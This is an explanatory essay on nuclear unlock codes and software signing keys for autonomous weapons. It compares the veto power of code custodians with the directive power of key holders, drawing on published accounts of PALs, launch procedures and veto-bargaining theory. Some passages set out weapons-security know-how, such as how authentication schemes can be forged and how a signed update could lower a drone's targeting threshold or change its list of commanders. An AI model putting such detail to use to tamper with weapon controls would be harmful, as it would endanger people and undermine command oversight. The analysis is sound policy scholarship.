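# Veto power and directive power: what holders of nuclear codes and software signing keys can do

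## What do an unlock code and a software signature each do?

Many nuclear weapons contain a permissive action link (PAL), a lock that prevents arming until someone enters the correct secret code. Weapons that run on software, such as drones and guided missiles, can be built to install new software only if an approved office has digitally signed it with a signing key, a long secret number. A custodian is a person or office that holds such codes or keys on behalf of those entitled to give orders.

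A custodian can withhold an unlock code, which leaves a nuclear weapon locked, or a signature, which keeps new software out of a drone. The holder of a signing key may also be able to change a drone's behaviour by putting new software into it, because software determines much of what a drone does. President Trump addressed that possibility on June 5, 2026, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which directed agencies to ensure that no company could block, disable or materially modify the AI systems US forces depend on without the government's knowledge and approval.

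### How a permissive action link works

The United States developed PALs because it had stationed nuclear weapons where it could not be sure of controlling them. Computer scientist Ross Anderson's textbook chapter *Nuclear Command and Control* quotes a report to President Kennedy about allied aircraft in Germany and Turkey. The aircraft stood ready on the runway with working American nuclear weapons aboard and a foreign pilot in the cockpit, and the only sign of US control was an 18-year-old sentry with a carbine. The sentry at the German airfield told a visiting inspector that he would shoot the pilot if the pilot tried to take off without permission, and the inspector told him to shoot the bomb instead. In 1962 Kennedy ordered technical controls to bring the weapons dispersed to NATO commands, about 7,000 by Anderson's figure, under American control.

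A PAL sits in the weapon's arming path, the series of components that must all work before the weapon can detonate. The earliest PALs were three-digit mechanical combination locks. Some blocked the space where a crew had to insert firing components, and others interrupted an electrical circuit. Because someone could wire around a lock near the surface, engineers buried later PALs deep inside the warhead. In some designs they also added a protective skin that ruins the weapon if pierced.

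To unlock one early type of PAL, used on missiles, the crew plugged a portable device into the weapon and entered a four-digit code. A later type, used on bombs, let the crew enter the code from the cockpit. Some four-digit locks split the code between two people so that neither could unlock the weapon alone. Newer PALs take six digits, and the most recent type described in the public literature takes twelve. Codes probably can't get much longer than that. Anderson reports that the US weapons laboratories found that soldiers could not use passwords of more than twelve digits under battlefield conditions.

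Short codes are safe only because the lock limits wrong tries. A thief who could try a six-digit code every ten seconds would get through all 1,000,000 possibilities in under four months. If the lock allowed only ten tries, for example, the thief's chance would be 1 in 100,000. On newer types, too many wrong entries disable the weapon, which must then go back to the weapons plant for reassembly. By the late 1980s, specialists believed that even a thief with the drawings and the skills of a national laboratory could not detonate such a weapon without the code.

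Entering the right code closes the switch and makes the weapon usable, but does not fire it, move it or give it a target. Anderson gives the American rule for what else has to happen as "authorization, environment, intent". The president or a lawful successor must have authorized the use. The weapon must have sensed the physical conditions of a real delivery, such as zero gravity for a missile warhead or thousands of times the force of gravity for an artillery shell. The officer commanding the aircraft, ship or unit must also unambiguously command the weapon's use, which for intercontinental missiles takes two officers, each turning a key.

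The PAL enforces only the authorization part of this rule, and sometimes only part of that. When B-1 bombers stood on alert, crews unlocked the PALs before takeoff but could not use the weapons until they received another code. Authentication codes, which show that an order is genuine, are separate secrets and do not open the lock.

A president who decides to use nuclear weapons may need to unlock many of them at once. If they all shared one code, a technician who learned it while servicing a lock, for example to replace its power supply, could unlock every weapon in the arsenal. Designers therefore considered giving each small batch of weapons its own code and deriving all of those codes from a single "universal unlock" that only the president or a successor could issue. If U is the universal value and g identifies a batch, then the batch code f(U, g) must be easy to compute from U, but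 nobody who knows the batch code should be able to work back to U. Anderson writes that US systems now achieve this with public-key cryptography, which is also used to produce software signatures.

Published accounts document the types of PAL, the lengths of the codes, the limit on wrong tries and the way a weapon disables itself. How the right code unlocks the warhead is mostly guesswork. One popular guess is that the code decrypts the timing data for the explosives around the core, so a thief would have the bomb but not the timing needed to fire it. This explanation does not suit a simple spherical bomb, whose detonators should all fire within about 100 nanoseconds, leaving little timing to hide. It suits newer warheads better, since their cores are not spherical and may need uneven timing. But later PALs also accept several codes for different groups of weapons, and training codes that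 give a useful response in an exercise without unlocking anything. A single decryption key could not do all of that. Another guess is that the lock physically moves parts into position. Under any of these theories, the code contains no target and no order to launch.

### How a signed update works

Over a weapon's life, engineers may correct errors in its software, load new maps, or replace the weights of a neural network, the numbers that determine how the network responds to sensor data. Signing is the usual way to keep out files sent by an enemy. *Why Software Signing (Still) Matters* (Kalu and Davis, 2025) describes signing as a process that binds a producer's identity to a particular piece of software.

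Signing a file begins with computing its hash, a short fingerprint of the file. A hash function turns a file of any length into a number of fixed length. The widely used SHA-256 returns 256 bits, enough for about 10^77 different values. Changing a single bit of the file produces a completely different hash, and nobody has found two files with the same SHA-256 hash. The signer's computer combines the hash with the signing key to produce a signature, which accompanies the file. The device that receives the file computes the hash again and checks the signature against it with a public key, a second number that matches the signing key. The public key can check signatures but cannot make them, so it need not be secret.

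In RSA, a standard signature scheme, the signer picks two prime numbers, say 3 and 11, and multiplies them to get 33. The public key is 33 together with the exponent 3. The signing key is the exponent 7, which works because 3 × 7 = 21 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by (3 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 20. Suppose the hash of the update is 4. The signer computes 4^7 = 16,384 and divides it by 33, and the remainder, 16, is the signature. The device computes 16^3 = 4,096 and divides it by 33, which leaves a remainder of 4. This matches the hash, so the device installs the file. If someone had altered the file and its hash had become 5, the device would still get 4 from the signature and would reject the update. Anyone can factor 33 and recover the signing key, but real RSA keys use a product of 600 digits or more, which no one has a practical way to factor.

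Many devices repeat the check whenever they start up, a practice known as secure boot. A small program that the manufacturer permanently fixed in the chip runs first and checks the signature on the next program before starting it. That program checks the one after, and so on up to the device's main software. If a check fails, the device stops or falls back to an earlier version. Checking at installation catches bad updates, and checking again at start-up also catches later changes to the stored software.

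Neither check catches an old file with a genuine signature. A version with a known flaw was properly signed when it was new, so its signature still passes. Kalu and Davis list attacks in which someone supplies outdated software in place of the current version. Designers commonly add a counter to the device so that it refuses anything older than what it has already installed.

Signatures matter most where files pass through many hands. Kalu and Davis give the example of an air-gapped network, one with no outside connection, into which people carry software on removable media. A bare checksum would show that the file matches a published fingerprint, but not who published it. With a signature, the courier's honesty hardly matters, because the check fails if the file is changed on the way. This helps an army that must update equipment in the field over links it does not trust. The steps described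 here are those of ordinary computing, and applying them to a given weapon is an inference, because armed forces publish little about how particular weapons check their software.

A valid signature shows that someone used the signing key on this exact file and that the file has not changed since. It is not evidence that the software is safe, because the device's check uses only a hash, a signature and a public key, and does not examine what the program will do when it runs. A program with a dangerous error passes as easily as a good one. So does a program with a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only under a condition its maker chose, or a file that a thief signed with a stolen key.

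A signature also doesn't show who wrote the software. The author, meaning the person or team that writes or trains it, may work in a different office or company from the custodian who signs it. Much of the content may come from third parties. Kalu and Davis cite an analysis by the software firm Synopsys in which open-source components made up about 80% of the code in typical applications.

A custodian who refuses to sign new software blocks a change, but a device that checks signatures only on its software keeps running the version it has. Refusing an unlock code blocks use of the weapon itself, because a nuclear weapon with a PAL stays locked without the code.

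### Veto power and directive power

Montesquieu drew the relevant distinction in *The Spirit of the Laws* (1748), in the chapter on the English constitution (book XI, chapter 6), between a faculty of enacting (*faculté de statuer*) and a faculty of preventing (*faculté d'empêcher*). Someone with the faculty of enacting can ordain something on their own authority or correct what someone else has ordained. Someone with the faculty of preventing can only annul a decision someone else has made, as the tribunes could in ancient Rome. Montesquieu wanted the king to share in legislation only through the faculty of preventing, and thought liberty would end if a monarch could also enact laws.

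Two details of Montesquieu's account apply to unlock codes and software signatures. First, he treats the right to correct a measure as part of the power to enact it. An official who can only accept or reject a finished text has a veto, but the power to rewrite even one line goes beyond a veto. By the same test, a custodian who can only sign or reject a file written by others is in the tribune's position, but being able to edit the file before signing it would give them more than a veto. Second, he holds that when someone with the faculty of preventing approves a measure, they are only declaring that they will not use their veto. Entering an unlock code fits that description well, because someone else has ordered the use of the weapon and the custodian is choosing not to block it.

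Veto power is the ability to stop something from happening without the ability to choose what happens instead. Directive power is the ability to determine what a weapon or force does. Montesquieu was writing about legal rights, but these definitions concern what people are able to do. The difference matters because a custodian may be able to do things that no law or superior authorized.

The White House memorandum of June 2026 covers both powers. It lists things that no commercial entity or adversary may be able to do without the government's knowledge and approval, including preventing the use of an AI system, disabling or degrading it, and materially modifying it. Preventing use and disabling are vetoes, and material modification can be directive. Degrading is harder to classify. Making a system worse at everything is a partial veto, but someone who makes it worse against only some targets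 has begun to choose what it does.

### What counts as an autonomous weapon

The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually known as Directive 3000.09, defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". A person still switches the system on, but software then chooses the specific target.

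A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected, although software may help to find, track and home in on them. The directive is fairly strict about what counts as a specific group, which can be a particular formation of enemy tanks but not a particular model of tank. A missile that homes in on the tank its gunner chose is therefore semi-autonomous, while a munition that searches for any tank of a given model is autonomous.

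Some autonomous weapons are operator-supervised, which means that the software selects targets and a person can stop an engagement before unacceptable damage occurs. That person has a veto over each engagement, provided they have enough time and information to use it. Even a perfect supervisor could stop an attack but not choose a different one.

If the algorithms or intended targets of an approved autonomous weapon change so much that it falls outside the earlier approval, the Department of Defense generally requires a new review by three senior officials before formal development and another before fielding. Reviewers must also verify before fielding that tests have shown the system can be reprogrammed quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. US policy thus requires a way to change what these weapons do after they enter service, and a signing key is the natural way to control who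 can make those changes.

This wording dates from January 2023 and is due to change. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* still listed it as the latest version in March 2026, and noted that international forums have no agreed definition of lethal autonomous weapons. The White House memorandum then gave the Secretary of War 90 days, until September 3, to issue an update, and ordered yearly reviews after that. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, published on July 24, described the update as pending and favoured tightening the existing terms. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, goes further and proposes treating a kill chain, the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system in its own right, which would require a new definition. On that view, the key to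 shared targeting software could matter more than the key to any one model of drone.

### The claim to be tested

An unlock code only unlocks a nuclear weapon, so its custodian can do no more than permit or refuse a use that others have ordered. A software signature can admit any program that the hardware can run. The lock receives one bit, a yes or a no, while a one-megabyte update contains eight million bits of instructions and data, all admitted by a single valid signature. If this is right, the custodian of an autonomous weapon's signing key has directive power as well as a veto. The claim would be wrong about nuclear weapons if the people who hold the codes could do more than open locks, and wrong about software if custodians could only accept or reject what others had written, perhaps because the device requires a countersignature (a second signature, made with a different key by someone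 other than the author) or a threshold signature (one that takes any k of n key holders acting together).

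## Can people who hold nuclear codes do anything besides refuse?

The order that launches American nuclear missiles is reportedly about 150 characters long. *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025), a study for the Federation of American Scientists, lists its contents: a strike plan, a launch time, authentication codes, and codes that unlock the missiles and warheads. The plan and the time determine what the crews do, and the authentication codes give them reason to believe that the order came from the president. Someone who held only the unlock codes would have no plan to send and no way to convince a crew that an order was genuine.

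### What an unlock code leaves out

The president cannot unlock the missiles either. The code that the president or a military aide carries, on a card known as the "biscuit", only identifies the president to the Pentagon's command center. A machine at the National Security Agency generates a new code each day. After the president chooses a plan, staff at the command center encode the order and broadcast it. Each missile crew takes a sealed card from a safe, compares the codes on it with those in the message, and types the plan number into a computer, which changes the missiles' targets from the open ocean, where they point in peacetime, to those in the plan. The crew then enters the unlock codes and turns its keys at the appointed time.

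Someone who controls only one of several conditions necessary for a result can prevent it but cannot bring it about alone. The custodian of nuclear unlock codes is in this position, because a detonation at a particular place requires an unlocked weapon, a means of delivering it and an officer who orders its use. If the custodian tried to start a war by sending the codes to every crew, the missiles would not launch, because no crew would have an authenticated order. Nor would the codes let the custodian redirect a missile to a different city.

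The history of the Minuteman missile supports this reasoning, because the missile was in service for 15 years before the Air Force added an outside code. Blair (2015), a Princeton researcher who had served on Minuteman launch crews, writes that before 1977 the unlock panel in each launch center was set to eight zeros. The crews knew this, so the lock did not stop them. The Air Force told Congress that no one had ever used such a code to enable or launch a Minuteman, but Blair cites a 1973 technical manual that instructed crews to keep the switches at 00000000 and gave them a launch checklist with no step for entering anything else.

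In 1977 Strategic Air Command, which ran the missiles, installed panels that kept them from responding to a crew's launch signals without a code from higher authority. The crew still had to turn the enabling switch and then the keys. The code therefore gave higher authority a veto over a launch but no means of carrying one out.

For missiles, this lock is in the launch equipment. Technicians unlock the PALs of missile warheads before fitting the warheads to the missile (Blair, Philippe and Weiner, *Right of Launch*, 2020). The code in the launch order therefore unlocks a missile on alert roughly as a PAL code unlocks a bomb in storage.

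The argument applies to a custodian who has only the code. A custodian who also had a bomb, an aircraft and a willing crew could choose a target, but that power would come from the bomb and the aircraft. A pilot carrying an unlocked bomb would have the same power without ever holding a code.

Some newer PALs also accept codes that permanently disable the weapon. This is a stronger veto because no later code can undo it. One public account suggests that PAL codes can set the explosive yield of some weapons. If that is right, a custodian who chose the yield would have a narrow directive power over how much the weapon destroys, but not where.

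### Authentication codes and false orders

Launch crews act on a message that passes their checks. Anyone who could produce such a message would choose the plan, the time and the targets, so the claim that custodians can only refuse does not apply to people who hold authentication codes.

In *Nuclear Command and Control*, Anderson gives a small example of how an enemy could alter an order without knowing the secret key. A commander and a subordinate agree that each order will be a three-digit number. Their key has two parts. Even numbers mean "attack Russia" and odd numbers mean "attack China", and a genuine order leaves a remainder of 12 when divided by 337. Only 12, 349 and 686 pass this test. An enemy who knows the scheme but not the key has about a 1 in 337 chance of inventing a valid order. But suppose that enemy intercepts the number 12 and knows that the commander means to attack Russia.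 Adding 337 gives 349, which also leaves a remainder of 12 but is odd, so the subordinate accepts the order and attacks China.

A better scheme makes the check number depend on the order. Let 1 stand for Russia and 2 for China, and let the key be two secret numbers, a and b, each from 0 to 336, which the commander uses only once. The check number is the remainder when a times the order, plus b, is divided by 337. If a is 50 and b is 20, the check number is 70 for order 1 and 120 for order 2. An enemy who sees order 1 with the check number 70 learns only that a and b add up to 70 or 407. Every value of a is still possible, and each gives a different check number for order 2, so the enemy is back to a 1 in 337 chance of guessing it. Real systems can use longer numbers to make that chance much smaller.

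This repair keeps out strangers but not the people who hold the key. The subordinate needs a and b to check an order, and anyone who has them can also compose one. Software signatures avoid this problem because devices check them with the public key, but they are long for some military radio systems. The extremely low frequency system that the US Navy once used to reach submerged submarines carried about one bit a minute, so a 2,048-bit signature would have taken about 34 hours to arrive.

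The Pentagon has worried about the risk of a false order. Blair (2003), in *Hair-Trigger Nukes Risk Catastrophic Terrorism*, reports an inquiry into how hackers might break into the Navy's communications network. It found that they might seize control of radio towers such as the one at Cutler, Maine, and send a launch order to Trident submarines, each with about 200 nuclear warheads. The Navy's crews received elaborate new instructions for confirming orders, after which they would have rejected a firing order that they would previously have carried out immediately. Blair does not explain how the hackers would have matched the codes in the crews' safes, so it is hard to judge how close the danger was. The new instructions addressed whether an order was genuine, and better locks on the weapons would not have helped against a false order that the crews believed.

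Presidents have also lost control of their own cards. Bill Clinton reportedly mislaid his for months. After Ronald Reagan was shot in 1981, hospital staff threw away his clothes with the card in them, and the FBI recovered it from a trash can. Someone who found a current card would still have needed to reach the command center and pass for the president. Robert Kehler, a former head of US Strategic Command, told Knight-Boyle that officers who received an unprompted presidential call about nuclear weapons would ask questions and convene advisers. An impostor would have a better chance in a real emergency, when officers would expect the call and the president might have less than ten minutes to decide.

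The NSA generates the president's daily code and also issues the launch codes for missiles. Someone there with access to both would have most of what they needed to forge a launch order, including the part that would persuade a crew to act. Public accounts do not establish whether any one person has that access. The claim that code holders can only refuse therefore depends partly on how the NSA divides these secrets among its staff.

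### Choosing whom to arm

When American doctrine moved from massive retaliation to a more measured response, presidents needed to be able to arm part of the arsenal, such as all the nuclear artillery in Germany (Anderson's example), and leave the rest locked. One type of PAL, originally designed for the warhead of the Lance battlefield missile, held six six-digit codes, any of which would allow arming. A weapon could therefore belong to several groups at once, and a code sent to one group would leave weapons outside it locked.

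The same holds for long-range missiles. Blair and colleagues distinguish a selective unlock code, which lets crews fire only the missiles in the chosen option, from a universal one, which lets them fire all their missiles. In a united chain of command, the president decides which code goes out, and the custodian has no say in that decision.

If the command splits, two generals may each claim to be the lawful commander and ask for the codes. A custodian can veto both requests by refusing, but one who sends the codes to only one general decides which side has usable nuclear weapons, and may well decide who wins. The custodian does not choose targets, but if the generals have different plans, arming one of them amounts to choosing between those plans.

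Governments have worried about losing control of their nuclear weapons during conflicts. In April 1961, when French generals in Algeria rebelled against President de Gaulle, the French government set off a test device there, reportedly to keep it out of the rebels' hands. In 1974, during an armed quarrel between two NATO members, the US defense secretary learned that many of the American weapons in the region had no PALs (locks that require a code) and that some local commanders wanted the weapons. With locks, a government would not have had to blow up a device or rely on guards, but both sides in a civil conflict would have needed to win over whoever held the codes.

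Custodians cannot easily take back a code they have released. Blair and colleagues describe a president who orders a small nuclear strike while boarding a helicopter. Fearing that communications may fail, the president also releases the universal code so that commanders can respond if the war grows. Strategic Command and the Pentagon's command center could then order more strikes without the president. A submarine crew that had lost contact could fire more missiles, since submarines can pause a launch sequence and resume it later. To restore the lock, the NSA must issue new codes, and couriers must carry them and the associated equipment to each base and submarine. That often takes a full day at a missile base, and a submarine may need days or weeks to return to port.

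Blair and colleagues conclude that the United States should rely less on limited nuclear strikes. They base their argument on a study of procedures, because no country has fought a limited nuclear war. A president could avoid the worst of the problem by releasing only selective codes. But a selective release may still include codes for back-up strikes in case a missile fails or a target survives, and whoever holds those codes can carry out the strikes without going to the custodian again.

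### The people who write the code software

Sandia National Laboratories, the government laboratory that designs PALs, also built the Code Management System, which the armed forces use to recode, lock and unlock their weapons. According to Sandia Lab News' *Modernized system to manage codes for nation's nuclear weapons complete*, the system had nine software products when it went into use in Europe, and Sandia wrote all of their roughly 160,000 lines of code. Sandia Lab News' *Labs Accomplishments* (2026) reports that Sandia has since developed several updates to the system for the W80-4, a cruise missile warhead, and delivered them to the Defense Threat Reduction Agency. Staff then installed them at military sites, and the updated system is now in use in the US stockpile.

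Nuclear codes, like drones, have software authors as well as custodians. A dishonest author might be able to write software that leaked codes, or that set a weapon to a code the author already knew, so that an accomplice who had the weapon could arm it. The software might also make a weapon reject the right code, which would give the author a hidden veto. None of this would aim or launch a weapon. But Sandia's system also helps keep command messages secret and authentic, and a flaw there might help someone pass off a false order. An author who planted such a flaw might gain a power over the force that an honest custodian, who holds only an unlock code, does not have.

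Competing agencies guard against such risks by trying to break into one another's designs during testing. In one set of tests, engineers set off the protective charge that destroys a code-holding device carried on airborne command posts, and found that fragments of its chip one millimeter across had survived. Programmers then rewrote the software to split each secret into two parts stored more than a millimeter apart, so that no fragment would hold a whole secret. Sandia says its newer system encrypts PAL data from end to end on weapons that can support it, so recoding never exposes the data. These precautions protect the codes from thieves and from staff in the field. It is harder to guard against an author inside the laboratory, whose work is part of the protection.

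The weapons contain software too, although less than a modern drone. GAO's *Nuclear Weapons Cybersecurity* (2023), a report by Congress's auditors, gives the example of the control unit inside the B61-12 bomb, which manages detonation functions. Officials told the auditors that older weapons contain little information technology at risk, and that designs entering the stockpile after 2030 may contain more. As of May 2023, the agency responsible for the weapons had no inventory of this software and no realistic model of the threats to it. The argument that code holders can only refuse therefore fits older weapons best. It will still hold for the unlock codes of newer weapons, but the holders of those codes will be a smaller share of the people who could interfere with the weapons.

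### How long a refusal lasts

Refusing to supply the code prevents a weapon's use only while the lock holds. A 2020 paper for the Institute for Security and Technology by the political scientist Vipin Narang describes permissive action links (PALs) as devices that *delay* the use of a weapon by the people who have it until someone supplies the code. Withholding the code may only delay a patient and skilled holder.

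How long a custodian's refusal can delay someone who has seized a weapon depends on the lock. A four-digit mechanical lock has 10,000 combinations. Someone who could try one every ten seconds, with no limit on wrong tries, would need about 28 hours to try them all and 14 hours on average to find the right one. About half of the American warheads in Europe still had four-digit locks some twenty years after development of permissive action links (PALs) began. A custodian's refusal might have held off a rebellious unit for a day, long enough for loyal troops to arrive if they were nearby. It would have done much less against a government that had seized the whole site.

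Modern weapons are far better protected because they disable themselves when someone tampers with them. Some designs release gas that deforms and chemically alters the plutonium core, and others use shaped charges to destroy essential components. Anderson notes that the designers assume a government willing to steal a shipment of bombs would also be willing to ruin several of them, and lose some of its technicians, to get one that worked. They therefore have to make every weapon hard to open, since a method that worked one time in ten would be enough for a thief with ten bombs.

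A government with a captured weapon could also take it apart and use the material in a new bomb. That would take time and expertise, but the government would not need the custodian's code.

### Why designers accept a veto

In *Guarding the Guardians* (1992), a study of civilian control over American nuclear weapons, the political scientist Peter Feaver explained the pressures that lead governments to let people block the weapons they rely on most. Leaders want the weapons to work whenever they order their use and never otherwise. These demands conflict because giving more people the means to launch makes it likelier both that an order will get through and that someone will launch without one. Giles David Arceneaux of the University of Colorado treats this conflict as the fundamental problem of nuclear command, and argues that states endanger stability when they delegate the ability to launch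 to lower commanders early in a crisis.

The voting system for land-based missiles shows how designers trade one demand against the other. Five crews of two officers control each squadron of 50 missiles, and any two crews can launch it. Knight-Boyle points out that the launch would go ahead even if all six officers in three crews refused. In general, if any k of n parties can act, it takes n − k + 1 refusals to stop them, which here means four crews. Four officers could stop a launch if each belonged to a different crew, since both members of a crew must turn their keys.

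Invented numbers can illustrate this rule's effect. Suppose each crew has a 10% chance of being dead, cut off or unwilling when a real order comes. The order would fail 41% of the time if all five crews had to act, but only about once in 2,200 times if any two were enough. Suppose also that each crew has a 1 in 1,000 chance of trying to launch without an order. The chance of an unauthorized launch would then be about one in 100,000 if two crews were enough, and one in a million billion if all five were needed.

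These figures assume that the crews fail independently, but people often don't. Anderson recounts how airmen at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota mistakenly loaded six live nuclear warheads onto a bomber in 2007. Handlers, ground crew, a control center and the navigator could each have caught the error, but all of them skipped a check or did it badly, and the weapons were missing for 36 hours.

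An outside unlock code greatly reduces the danger of rogue crews, because even five crews acting together could not launch without it. The drawback is that a real order fails if the code does not arrive. This design gives the code's custodian a veto, whether or not anyone wanted the custodian to use judgment. The motive for it can be practical. In Blair's account of 1977, Strategic Air Command wanted to save money by using fewer crews, which meant letting one officer sleep on duty. That weakened the rule that two people must always watch each other, so the command removed the enabling code from the launch center to compensate.

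The armed forces resisted PALs for years. They eventually accepted them, partly because the locks left commanders freer to scatter weapons across many sites in a crisis, making them harder for an enemy to destroy, without losing control over their use.

Where planners worried more that the weapons might not be used when needed, they left out the veto or weakened it. Until 1992, the commander of North American air defense had advance authority to use low-yield weapons under strict conditions. American submarine crews could technically launch without an outside code until 1997. Britain worried that an attack might kill everyone entitled to give orders, so its submarines carry the arming material in safes under the officers' control, with a letter from the prime minister on when to use the weapons.

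A government can also split an unlock code mathematically into shares. Anderson describes a rule that would let any two cabinet ministers, any three generals, or one minister and two generals reconstruct the code if the prime minister were dead. No one in that group could permit or block a launch alone.

The opposite arrangement gives every participant a veto. On October 27, 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American warships dropped practice depth charges near the Soviet submarine B-59. Its captain thought war had begun and wanted to fire a nuclear torpedo. All three senior officers aboard had to agree, and one of them, Vasily Arkhipov, refused. His refusal was enough to stop the launch, though he could not have ordered the submarine to do anything else.

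### What a veto can buy

Arkhipov blocked a single decision. A custodian who foresees many decisions may have influence without refusing anything, because a commander who expects a refusal will ask for something the custodian can accept. Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal's *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (1978) analyzes this kind of bargaining, using the case of an official who proposes a public budget to voters. The voters can accept the proposal or reject it and fall back on a budget that is already fixed, but they cannot propose their own.

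The same model describes a commander and a custodian. Outcomes lie on a line that measures how far a war goes, with a ceasefire at 0, the present conventional fighting at 4, and the large nuclear strike that the commander wants at 10. Smaller strikes lie between 4 and 10. The commander proposes a point on the line. If the custodian releases the codes, the proposal takes effect, and otherwise the war continues at 4. Each of them prefers outcomes closer to the point they want, and the custodian releases the codes if the proposal and 4 are equally close to the custodian's preferred point.

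With no custodian, the outcome would be 10. Suppose the custodian wants 6. The status quo is 2 away from that, so the custodian will accept anything from 4 to 8. The commander knows this and proposes 8, which the custodian accepts. The veto has cut the strike by 2 points although the custodian never refused anything. But the custodian is no better off than under the status quo, because 8 is just as far from 6.

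A custodian who wants 0 would accept only points from 0 to 4, and the commander has no interest in proposing anything below 4, so the war stays at 4. This custodian has stopped a nuclear strike but would much rather have a ceasefire, and cannot bring one about by withholding codes. Someone with unchecked control of the force could order it to stop fighting.

A veto also gives its holder less influence when the status quo is worse for them. If the present fighting were at 1 instead of 4, a custodian who wants 6 would be 5 away from it and would accept anything from 1 to 11, so the commander could get the full 10. With the status quo at 4, a custodian who wants 7 or more also has no effect, because 10 is at least as close to their preferred level as 4 is.

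Romer and Rosenthal assume that the proposer knows what the other side will accept. Charles Cameron's *Veto Bargaining* (2000), a study of American presidents and Congress, drops that assumption, which makes threats important. Suppose the commander wants 10 and thinks the custodian may want either 5 or 6. A custodian who wants 5 accepts only 4 to 6, so a proposal of 6 is safe but leaves the commander 4 points short. A proposal of 8 leaves the commander 2 points short if the custodian wants 6, but 6 points short if the custodian wants 5 and refuses. If p is the chance that the custodian wants 6, the expected shortfall from proposing 8 is 2p + 6(1 − p), or 6 − 4p. That is less than 4, the shortfall from proposing 6, only when p is more than one half.

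A custodian who really wants 6 therefore has a reason to seem stricter. If the commander comes to believe that the custodian more likely wants 5, the commander will propose 6, which is what this custodian wants. Refusing a first proposal of 8 is one way to create that belief, and the custodian loses little by refusing, because 8 was no better for them than the status quo. Cameron found this kind of bargaining in postwar American government. Presidents vetoed only a small share of bills, but vetoes were much more common for major laws when the other party controlled Congress, and Congress often made concessions after a threat. Counting refusals alone would badly understate the influence of someone with a veto.

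Presidents and legislators bargain for months and meet again the next year, but a nuclear decision may allow only a few minutes. Any bargaining therefore has to happen earlier, while planners are drawing up the options. Lawyers take part throughout that work to keep the options within the law of armed conflict, so planners have a reason not to draft what the lawyers would reject.

When an order arrives, delay may work better than open refusal. Kehler told Knight-Boyle that an officer who received an inexplicable order should raise a hand and ask for more information instead of saying no. In 1974 Defense Secretary James Schlesinger reportedly told the military to check with him before carrying out any nuclear launch order from President Nixon. Schlesinger held no code that could have stopped a launch, and the president could have dismissed him. The bargaining model leaves out dismissal, but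 a threat to refuse loses its force if the commander can quickly appoint someone who will agree.

### When the choice is only whether to fire

The commander could reach a compromise at 8 only because smaller strikes were available. If the only options are the full strike at 10 and the present fighting at 4, the custodian who wants 6 refuses, because the full strike is 4 points from that preference and the present fighting is only 2 points from it. The table gives the outcomes for four custodians when the status quo is 4 and the commander wants 10.

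| The custodian wants | The custodian accepts | Outcome if the commander can propose any point | Outcome if only 4 and 10 are possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 4 to 6 | 6 | 4 |
| 6 | 4 to 8 | 8 | 4 |
| 7 | 4 to 10 | 10 | 10 |

A yes-or-no choice makes moderate custodians as obstructive as extreme ones. It also removes most of the value of bluffing, because the commander has nothing smaller to offer. A commander who expects to face a custodian at 5 or 6 would do better to prepare limited options in advance.

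A custodian could try to make proposals, instead of only answering them, by attaching conditions to the release of the codes. A custodian who wants 6 could offer the codes for a strike at 6 and nothing larger. The commander, who wants 10, would accept because 6 is closer to 10 than the conventional war at 4. But this power would not help a custodian who wants a ceasefire, because the commander would reject any offer below 4 and continue the conventional war.

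Two rival commanders would change that. Suppose one wants 10 and the other wants to wind the war down to 2, and that if only one of them has usable nuclear weapons, that one will win the struggle for command. The custodian, who wants 0, can then move the war from 4 to 2 by arming the second commander, which refusing could not do. The custodian still depends on finding a commander who wants something close to a ceasefire.

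A custodian who holds separate codes for separate groups of weapons, and is independent enough to release them one at a time, has another option besides allowing or refusing a whole order. Suppose an order covers three groups, aimed at airfields, ports and cities. A single code would let the custodian allow all of it or none, but one code per group makes eight outcomes possible, including an attack on airfields alone if the custodian releases only the first code. Montesquieu counted the right to correct a measure as part of the power to enact it, and removing the ports and cities is a correction, though it can only make the order smaller. In the American system, the selective code matches the option the president picked, so nobody further down is supposed to be able to release only part of an order.

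## What can the holder of a signing key change in an autonomous weapon?

A nuclear custodian who holds separate codes for separate groups of weapons can make an attack smaller by withholding some of them, but cannot add a target. The holder of a signing key may be able to add one, depending on which of the weapon's files the key covers. Armed forces do not publish which files their keys cover, but a weapon that uses software to select and attack targets needs, in some form, the seven kinds of content in the table, and an office could sign any of them.

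### What a signature may cover

| Signed content | What it does | What a change could do |
|---|---|---|
| Firmware | Starts the drone and runs its sensors, radio and motors | Stop the drone from working, or replace the public keys that it uses to check other files |
| Flight software | Steers the drone and sets what happens if it loses its radio link | Send it by another route, or make it land, return or carry on when the link fails |
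| Targeting software | Applies the rules for when to attack | Lower the certainty required before an attack, or remove the step at which a person can object |
| Model weights | Determine how a neural network classifies what the camera sees | Make the drone better or worse at recognizing some kinds of object |
| Target library | Lists the types of object the drone may attack | Add a type or remove one |
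| Area and time limits | Set where and when the drone may attack | Move, widen or shrink the area, or change the period |
| List of accepted commanders | Holds the public keys of the people whose orders the drone will carry out | Give control to someone new, or shut out someone who had it |

Firmware matters most because the other checks depend on it. To check a target library, a drone uses a stored public key belonging to the office that signs those libraries. If the manufacturer burned that key permanently into a chip, no update can alter it. If the key is stored in updatable firmware, whoever signs the firmware can replace the key, and the drone will then accept target libraries from a new source. So even if an army gives the firmware key to the manufacturer, the key for area limits to its lawyers and the key for the list of commanders to its generals, the manufacturer may be able to take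 over the other two roles.

Small changes to targeting software can have large effects. Suppose the software attacks only when it is at least 95% certain that an object is a listed target, and its estimates are accurate. One in 20 of its least certain attacks will then be a mistake. If a signed update lowers the threshold to 60%, that rises to two in five. By changing one number, the signer can increase how many mistakes the army makes without choosing any targets.

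The last three rows of the table are data, stored in short files. Retraining a neural network takes images, computing power and a good deal of testing, while adding a commander to the file that determines whose orders the drone carries out might take a single line.

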